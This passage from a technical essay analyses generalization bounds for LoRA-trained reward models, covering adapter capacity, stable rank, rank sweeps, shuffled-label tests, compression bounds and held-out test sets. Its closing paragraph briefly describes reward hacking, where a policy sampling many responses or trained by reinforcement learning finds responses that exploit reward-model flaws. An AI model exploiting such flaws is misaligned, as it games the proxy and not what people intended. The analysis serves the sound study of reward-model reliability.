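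Reward modelling resembles reinforcement learning in this respect, since two long responses yield a single label. Thinking Machines also note that the total loss during the first pass over a dataset is an upper limit on the bits needed to memorize it. If a reward model's loss averages 0.55 nats per comparison during a first pass over 100,000 comparisons, memorizing the labels takes at most about 79,000 bits. So even a rank-1 adapter should have enough storage to learn from these comparisons, although it might still be unable to express the right function.

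This surplus makes LoRA attractive, but it makes bounds that must hold for every function in F useless. Suppose the adapters can fit any labels on 200,000 comparisons, made up of a training set of 100,000 and a fresh set of 100,000 from the same distribution. Then some f in F gets every training comparison right and every fresh one wrong. Its error rates on the two sets are 0 and 1, so its expected error rate differs from at least one of them by at least 0.5. A bound G on this difference that holds with high probability for one set also holds with high probability for both, so G must be at least 0.5.

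With a training error of 25%, such a bound allows a test error of 75%, which is vacuous. A sharper covering argument or a better constant wouldn't help, because the class contains functions that fit the training set and fail on other data. A tighter bound has to treat some functions in F differently from others.

### Why token storage is only a rough guide to labels

A rank-16 adapter may not be able to fit arbitrary labels on 200,000 comparisons. A random sequence gives the adapter 64 targets at 64 positions, whereas a comparison gives it one target, which depends on a single number per response. At the 2 bits per parameter estimated from tokens, the rank-16 adapter on the last down matrix could store about 480,000 bits. But with a scalar head and no final normalization, it can't fit arbitrary labels on more than 11,008 comparisons, one for each input of the matrix, so the estimate is about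 44 times too high in this case. No similar limit is known for the other 223 matrices.

The amount of training also differs. Tan and colleagues trained their rank-16 adapter on each random sequence about 32,000 times. Meta's team trained the Llama 2 reward models for a single pass over the data, which leaves much less opportunity to memorize individual labels.

An adapter that can store a lot doesn't necessarily do so. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 2,000 addition problems with a rank-4 adapter, whose 2.2 million parameters could hold about 4.4 million bits. They measured how much better the model compressed the training answers than unseen answers, then subtracted the same difference for control adapters trained on other problems. By this measure, supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57.

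In another task, the adapters did memorize what they could not predict. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes among the training examples, and supervised training stored 92% of the codes' information. Reinforcement learning stored none, since the model rarely guessed a code and so was rarely rewarded for one. Reward models learn from given labels, so they are closer to the supervised case. The unpredictable part of their labels is annotator disagreement, and an adapter trained for many passes could well memorize some of it.

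### Stable rank

A trained adapter may also concentrate its update in a few directions. The *stable rank* of a matrix M measures this:

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

Here ‖M‖₂ is the spectral norm. The ratio is the same as the intrinsic dimension in the earlier lower bound for linear models. A rank-16 update with one singular value of 10 and fifteen of 1 has a stable rank of only 1.15.

*Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* measured the stable rank of BA for two sizes of RoBERTa on three language-understanding tasks, at ranks r from 1 up to the full width of the layer. It grew much more slowly than r and stayed within a narrow range. Accuracy was good while the stable rank of the adapted weights W₀ + BA stayed close to the base model's, but fell once that stable rank passed a threshold that depended on the task and the model. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, who did the study,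 conclude that LoRA works well because training keeps the update effectively low-rank.

The stable rank can't replace r in the capacity term, because the covering argument requires the class F to be fixed before seeing the data, and the stable rank is known only after training. An update with a low stable rank can also have many directions with small singular values. For example, an update with one singular value of 1 and fifteen of 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.15, but a cover with accuracy 1/n = 0.00001 has to account for all sixteen directions.

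Poor results at high ranks don't necessarily mean that the adapter has too much capacity. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen 3 8B by reinforcement learning on hard maths problems and got 79.3% accuracy at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. The collapse started at lower ranks when the batch size was larger, so it depended on the optimization as well as the rank. These results come from one seed and a fixed training protocol. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate for each rank with a similar model and dataset, and found that training went almost identically at every rank tried. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), however, recommends moderate ranks over very low ones.

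### Reward models at different ranks

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran the most relevant sweep, in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained reward models from PaLM 2 S, a Google language model, with adapters on the attention matrices only. The table gives accuracy on held-out data.

| What is trained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization | UI automation |
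|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 77.2% | 90.8% |
| Rank 4 | 78.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Rank 8 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 92.0% |
| Rank 16 | 75.0% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 92.2% |
| Whole model | 76.6% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 93.1% |

Accuracy rises steadily with rank only for UI automation, where the reward model judges actions in a phone's user interface. On the other three datasets, accuracy peaks at rank 4 or 8. The differences are small and have no error bars, and Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that rank has no significant effect. With the smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS, rank-4 adapters scored about two points below full training on helpfulness and summarization, but slightly above it on UI automation.

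The comparison with full training is stronger evidence against the capacity term than the differences between ranks are. The adapters contain less than 0.1% of the model's parameters, so full training trains over 1,000 times as many. If held-out accuracy followed a bound of order √(p/n), full training would do far worse, but its accuracy is within about three points of every adapter's and often slightly higher.

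*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) did find a drop at high rank when training a sentence-embedding model with the Bradley–Terry loss on only 750 examples. Average test accuracy was 67.6% at rank 4, 68.7% at rank 16 and 63.8% at rank 64. The paper attributes the drop to too many free parameters for the data. That is plausible with so few examples, but the experiment used one seed, 46 training steps and the same settings at every rank. It also kept α/r fixed, so the drop could come from the learning rate, as in Arunan's runs.

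Other choices seem to matter more than rank. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained LoRA reward models from ten base models on Anthropic's preference data. Pairwise accuracy varied from 60% to 72%, a much wider range than between the ranks in the table above, although some of the base models had already been trained as reward models. Adding four simple features of each response, such as its length and a toxicity score, raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points with few extra parameters. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) keeps the original language-model head and trains it to generate text alongside the reward head. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data without lowering the number of parameters, so a capacity term based on rank would not reflect the benefit.

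None of these results shows how the gap between training and test performance varies with rank. Sidahmed and colleagues report only held-out accuracy, and there seems to be no published sweep of LoRA reward models that reports both training and test performance. The closest figures are from Zhang and colleagues, who report training and test loss at ranks 1 to 512 on two classification datasets, CIFAR-100 (images) and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another).

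| Dataset | Rank | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.114 | 1.239 | 1.126 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 0.106 | 1.229 | 1.123 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 0.058 | 1.222 | 1.163 |
| MNLI | 1 | 0.951 | 0.874 | −0.077 |
| MNLI | 16 | 0.918 | 0.832 | −0.087 |
| MNLI | 512 | 0.865 | 0.768 | −0.097 |

A bound proportional to √r increases by a factor of 23 between rank 1 and rank 512. On CIFAR-100 the generalization gap grew by 3%, and on MNLI the validation loss was below the training loss at every rank. The bound can still be correct, but it doesn't describe how the gap changes with rank. If reward models behave the same way, rank would be a poor predictor of how much they overfit.

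### The missing test with shuffled labels

A fairly simple way to measure memorization would be to train reward models at several ranks, once on the annotators' labels and once on labels from coin flips. The coin-flip labels have no pattern to learn, so any training accuracy above 50%, beyond chance variation, is memorization.

Researchers have long used this test on other networks. *Resource-constrained knowledge diffusion processes inspired by human peer learning* (2023) cites an earlier finding that large networks can reach 100% training accuracy on random labels. In its own experiments, a much smaller network reached about 40% on ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. For LoRA, the nearest equivalent is Steele's topic classification experiment, in which low ranks could not fit all the corrupted labels. For reward models, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced 25%, 50% and 100% of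 the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 80.4%, 75.7% and 53.2%. These figures measure how well a reward model withstands noise. Testing its capacity would require measuring accuracy on the random labels themselves.

If training reaches accuracy a on coin-flip labels, the Rademacher complexity of the model's predictions, counted as +1 or −1, is at least about 2a − 1. At 98% accuracy the complexity is at least 0.96, and any bound based on it is useless. At 55% accuracy the lower limit is only about 0.10. A complexity of 0.10 would limit the gap between training and test error rates to roughly ten points, but the true complexity could be higher because training may have missed a better fit.

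If each prompt has four responses and all six pairs are compared, the coin flips contain a cycle in 40 of the 64 possible outcomes, and then no scores can fit all six comparisons. Even a model with unlimited capacity would reach only 89.6% accuracy on average. Using one comparison per prompt avoids this. The learning rate should be tuned at each rank for the lowest training loss, with no weight decay, or a failure to fit could reflect poor optimization. It would also help to record accuracy after a single pass through the data, which is closer to how developers train reward models.

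Varying the number of comparisons would show how far token storage overstates the capacity for labels. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter in the running example should fit about 5 million coin-flip labels. If it can fit only 50,000, the estimate is 100 times too high.

The models trained on real labels would supply the missing measurement of the gap between training and held-out accuracy, provided that the held-out comparisons come from different prompts. If accuracy on coin-flip labels rises with rank while this gap stays flat, rank measures how much an adapter could memorize but not how much a reward model does memorize. If the two rise together, the capacity term puts the ranks in the right order, though its value is far too large. If rank 1 already fits all the coin flips, a higher rank can't add capacity on that dataset, so any change in the gap would need another explanation,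 such as the optimizer.

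## Getting a bound small enough to say something

A bound that allows every function in F the same gap can't be below 0.5 if the adapters can fit arbitrary labels on 200,000 comparisons. A *compression bound* avoids this limit by allowing a smaller gap for reward functions with shorter descriptions. Before seeing any comparisons, fix a code, meaning a rule that turns strings of bits into reward functions, such that no valid string is the beginning of another. Let C(f) be the number of bits that describe f. For any loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f that has a description satisfies

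R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (C(f)·log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For one f chosen in advance, the training loss is more than t below the expected loss with probability at most e^(−2nt²). For each f, we choose t so that e^(−2nt²) = δ·2^(−C(f)). Because no description is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−C(f)) add up to at most 1, so the probability that any f has a training loss more than its t below its expected loss is at most δ. Solving for t gives the bound.

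The class still contains functions that fit the training set and fail on other data, but describing them usually takes many bits. Listing arbitrary labels for 100,000 comparisons takes about 100,000 bits, and the bound on the gap is then 0.59. A 3,000-bit description of a reward model is too short to contain such a list.

In the running example, a rank-16 adapter at 16 bits per parameter takes 640 million bits to describe. The bound is 47, the same as Zhu and colleagues' bound on the average gap. With δ = 0.05, bounding the gap at 0.25 requires a description of at most about 18,000 bits. Bounding it at 0.1 requires at most about 2,900 bits, or one bit for every 35 comparisons.

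### SubLoRA and the first bounds for language models

*Bound to Disagree* traces these bounds to Zhou and colleagues, who in 2019 measured the complexity of image models by their code length. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). They needed a much shorter description of the model than LoRA gives, so they developed SubLoRA, which trains an adapter inside a random subspace.

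SubLoRA sets the vector of all D entries in the adapter's factors equal to Pw, where P is a fixed random D × d matrix. Training changes only the d entries of w. Lotfi and colleagues tried values of d from 5,000 to 200,000. Near the end of training, they round each entry of w to one of 11 or 17 learned values, then store the rounded entries with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for more common values. A random seed is enough to regenerate P and the starting weights, so the description needs only the coded entries, the learned values and a few settings.

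They used this method to pretrain GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, from random weights. The table gives their upper bounds, with each document counted as one example. Top-k error is the share of tokens that are not among the model's k most likely predictions.

| Measure | SubLoRA | LoRA only | Random subspace only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error | 96.4% | 100% | 96.5% | 99.99% |
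| Top-10 error | 77.9% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 99.98% |
| Top-100 error | 58.3% | 67.3% | 76.0% | 99.80% |
| Bits per token | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 15.6 |

With LoRA alone, the bound was vacuous for top-1 error but not for the other measures. The SubLoRA model itself was poor. It scored 10.5 bits per token on validation text, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally, and it often generated ungrammatical text.

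A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to reward modelling, because it fine-tunes a pretrained model on questions with two possible answers. With d = 30,000, the error bound was 35.3% on QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) and 38.9% on CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). Starting from random weights gave bounds of 71.7% and 53.4%, so pretraining helped. About 63% of QQP's pairs are not duplicates and about 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so always giving the more common answer has an error of about 37% on QQP and 30% on CoLA. This is a fairer baseline than the 50% error of random guessing, and the QQP bound is only slightly better than it, while the CoLA bound is worse. For comparisons between two responses, 50% is the right baseline if the order of the responses is random, because neither answer is then more common.

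In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points, which allows far longer model descriptions. LoRA without the random subspace then had a top-1 error bound of 78.2%, better than SubLoRA's 90.4%. For Llama 2 7B, rounded to 2 bits per parameter and evaluated on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound was 47.5%, with about 0.01 bits of model per token. At the same precision, a rank-16 adapter in the running example would have 800 bits per comparison.

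### Adapters of a few hundred bits

The safety judges in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* are a more useful precedent because they give one answer per example and start from a pretrained model. The study adapted five judges to four datasets. Ordinary LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 4 took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and all their bounds were vacuous, even with 300,000 training examples.

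Much smaller adapters did better. TinyLoRA, a method by Morris and colleagues, replaces the trained r × r matrix in LoRA-XS with a weighted sum of u fixed random matrices and trains only the u weights. One version shares these weights among all the matrices in a layer, so with u = 1 and 32 layers, the whole adapter is 32 numbers, or 64 bits at 2 bits each. Turning the rounded numbers back into weights requires a 16-bit scale factor for each layer, which adds 512 bits. The study's own variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale factor for the whole model, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

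These are the results for one of the judges, Qwen3Guard 8B, after rounding:

| Adapter | BeaverTails test error | BeaverTails bound | Egida test error | Egida bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 14.1% | 100% | 9.7% | 100% |
| LoRA-XS | 16.8% | 22.5% | 14.3% | 99.6% |
| LoRA-GT | 16.2% | 16.9% | 15.8% | 36.0% |

BeaverTails has 300,567 training examples, and Egida has 792. On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT bound is within a point of the test error, but that error is 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's across the five judges. Part of the improvement in the bounds comes from replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper one, which lowered them by about 1.5 points on average.

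These judges could already classify unsafe text before adaptation, so a few dozen numbers were enough to adjust them. An ordinary language model may need a larger change to become a reward model. A reward model already trained on other people's comparisons would be a starting point more like these judges.

### What has to change for a reward model

The natural loss for a reward model is the pairwise error, which is 1 if f(x, y⁺) ≤ f(x, y⁻) and 0 otherwise. It lies between 0 and 1, so the bound applies directly. The loss evaluates f twice, but the description specifies f only once, so using pairs adds no bits to its length.

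The log loss has no upper limit, so bounding it takes one more step. For language models, Lotfi and colleagues mixed the predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution. For comparisons, one could replace the preference probability p with (1 − α)p + α/2, which keeps the loss at or below log(2/α). At α = 0.1 the loss has a range of about 2.9, which makes the bound on the gap about 2.9 times as large as for a loss with a range of 1.

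The description must also include the scalar head, whose 4,096 weights take 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Those bits alone give a bound of 0.48. The safety judges avoid them by keeping the original next-token head and comparing the probabilities of the tokens "safe" and "unsafe". A reward model could likewise use the difference between the logits (the scores before softmax) of two tokens such as "good" and "bad", which adds no bits.

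The frozen model adds no bits to the description either, provided that pretraining didn't use the comparisons. Nor do the prompt template, the random seed and the choice of which matrices to adapt, provided that they were chosen without looking at the comparisons. Choosing among K options after looking at the comparisons adds log₂ K bits, so 1,000 options add only 10 bits.

Finally, the examples have to be independent. If the 100,000 comparisons come from 16,667 prompts, the simplest solution is to average the pairwise error over the six comparisons for each prompt and count each prompt as one example. A gap of 0.25 then allows about 3,000 bits, and a gap of 0.1 only about 480.

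### Which reductions are large enough

The next table applies the compression bound to the running example, with 100,000 independent comparisons, δ = 0.05 and a frozen head. The totals include scale factors and learned values where they affect the result.

| What is trained | Parameters | Bits each | Total bits | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 on all seven matrices per layer | 39,976,960 | 16 | 640 million | 47 |
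| The same, B only | 21,757,952 | 16 | 348 million | 35 |
| Rank 16 on all seven, binary factors | 39,976,960 | 1 | 40 million | 12 |
| Rank 1 on all seven, binary factors | 2,498,560 | 1 | 2.5 million | 2.9 |
| Rank 1 on query and value, binary factors | 524,288 | 1 | 524,000 | 1.3 |
| SubLoRA with d = 5,000 and 11 values | 5,000 | 3.5 | 17,500 | 0.25 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 4 on all seven | 3,584 | 2 | 10,752 | 0.19 |
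| Rank 1 on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, binary factors | 8,192 | 1 | 8,200 | 0.17 |
| LoRA-GT, one number per layer | 32 | 2 | 80 | 0.02 |

The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of bits, so cutting the bits by a factor of 16 cuts the gap by only a factor of four. Freezing one factor removes about half the bits, which is far from enough, and it limits the update's inputs or outputs to r fixed directions.

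Adapting fewer matrices can remove far more, but may prevent the adapter from making the changes the task needs. Feed-forward adapters did better than attention adapters both in training on code and in the storage tests by Tan and colleagues, so if only a few thousand bits are available, they are probably better used in the feed-forward matrices.

Binary factors reduce the bits per parameter instead. *BQ-LoRA* stores only the sign of each entry of A and B, plus one learned scale per matrix, which in practice cuts adapter storage by a factor of 13 to 16. During training, it keeps full-precision copies of the entries and computes gradients almost as if taking the sign had changed nothing. On Qwen2.5-7B, its training loss levelled off about 0.16 nats above that of a comparable 16-bit adapter, but its average benchmark score was higher, at 66.5 compared with 63.7. On Llama 2 models, it was competitive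 but not always the best.

The binary form also affects which updates training produces. The participation ratio of a rank-16 matrix, (Σ s_j)²/Σ s_j², is 16 if its singular values s_j are all equal and close to 1 if one dominates. The trained binary adapters had a ratio of 15.9, and the 16-bit adapters 8.1. So if a good reward model needs one large change and several small ones, a binary adapter may approximate it badly.

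Another option is to train an ordinary adapter and compress it afterwards. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) describes 3 or 4 bits per parameter as a reasonable compromise for language models. Going lower can be risky. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on maths problems and compressed them to about one bit per parameter in two ways. Uniform rounding kept 86% of the improvement on held-out problems. A more elaborate code reproduced the weights slightly more accurately but kept only 3%, partly because it deleted rows that were small but important. The two codes would have about the same complexity term, so the damage would show up in the training error. Choosing a code by its effect on the loss is therefore better than choosing it by how closely it reproduces the weights.

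Whichever method one uses, the bound applies to the compressed model and not necessarily to the original, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out. Anyone relying on the guarantee has to deploy the compressed version.

The smallest adapters have the tightest bounds, but their training error could be much higher. LoRA-GT, with a gap of 0.02, would have a lower error bound than a binary rank-1 adapter on one matrix unless LoRA-GT's training error was more than 15 points higher. There seems to be no published test of adapters this small on human comparisons, so it isn't clear which would have the lower bound.

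### Comparison with a held-out test set

Instead of compressing anything, one could set aside 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and measure the error of the finished reward model on them. Because the model doesn't depend on these comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it alone. With 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

√( log(20) / (2 × 10,000) ) = 0.012

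or 1.2 percentage points. This bound has no capacity term and works equally well for a rank-16 adapter, a fully trained model or a model that someone else trained in secret. A compression bound computed from all 100,000 comparisons would be as tight only if the description took 39 bits or fewer.

Holding out a test set leaves 10% fewer comparisons for training. This loss matters more when data are scarce, and scarcity is the main argument for certifying safety judges on their training data. A test set still gives the tighter bound on Egida, which has 792 training examples and 196 test examples. The ordinary LoRA adapter in the earlier table had a test error of 9.7%, the best of six settings on those test examples. With an allowance for that choice, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error below 21%, compared with the LoRA-GT bound of 36%.

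Test comparisons also have to be independent. If the 10,000 comparisons come from 1,667 prompts with six each, counting prompts instead of comparisons raises the margin from 1.2 points to 3.0. The prompts must also be absent from the training set, as in the rank sweep. Several finished models can be tested on the same comparisons if the margin is widened to account for the number of models. With 10,000 independent comparisons, testing 1,000 models raises the margin from 1.2 points to 2.2.

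### What a test set can't replace

Unlike a test set, a capacity bound can be calculated before any comparisons are collected, so it can help someone decide how many to collect. For the 17,500-bit SubLoRA adapter, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes about 606,000 comparisons. If training finds the adapter with the lowest training error, its expected error will then be at most about ten points above that of the best adapter in the class. The bound doesn't predict how good the best adapter will be.

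Choosing a policy cautiously also takes more than a test set. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if f̂ is fixed in advance, its log-likelihood on the test set exceeds that of f* by more than log 20, about 3, with probability at most 5%. The functions in F whose test log-likelihood is at most 3 below that of f̂ therefore form a 95% confidence set for f*, provided that f* is in F. But if F is large, this set also contains functions that fit the 10,000 test comparisons and are badly wrong everywhere else. A policy that has to do well under all of them can improve little, if at all, on the reference policy. Only a limit on the capacity of F ensures that every member of the set is close to f*.

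A short code could limit the size of F. If every function in F has a description of 2,900 bits, F has at most 2^2,900 members, and the allowed drop in log-likelihood on 100,000 comparisons is about 2,000. If the best fit has an average loss of 0.55, a constant reward function has a log-likelihood about 14,300 lower, so this confidence set excludes it, although the rank-16 adapter's set does not. However, f* must now belong to this F, which is a much stronger assumption than realizability at rank 16.

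A guarantee that covers every reward function in a class holds however someone searches the class. A test score, by contrast, becomes unreliable if people keep adjusting a model until it scores well on the same comparisons. Collecting a new test set fixes this, and for a single reward model that is usually easier than making the capacity term small.

Neither approach covers responses unlike those that annotators compared. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets an extremely high score. In a test set of 10,000 comparisons, such responses would change the error rate by at most about 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of 1.2. But if a policy samples 1,000 responses and returns the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that it returns one of these. Reinforcement learning can make them even more common, so a bound for the trained policy would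 need new comparisons between its own responses.
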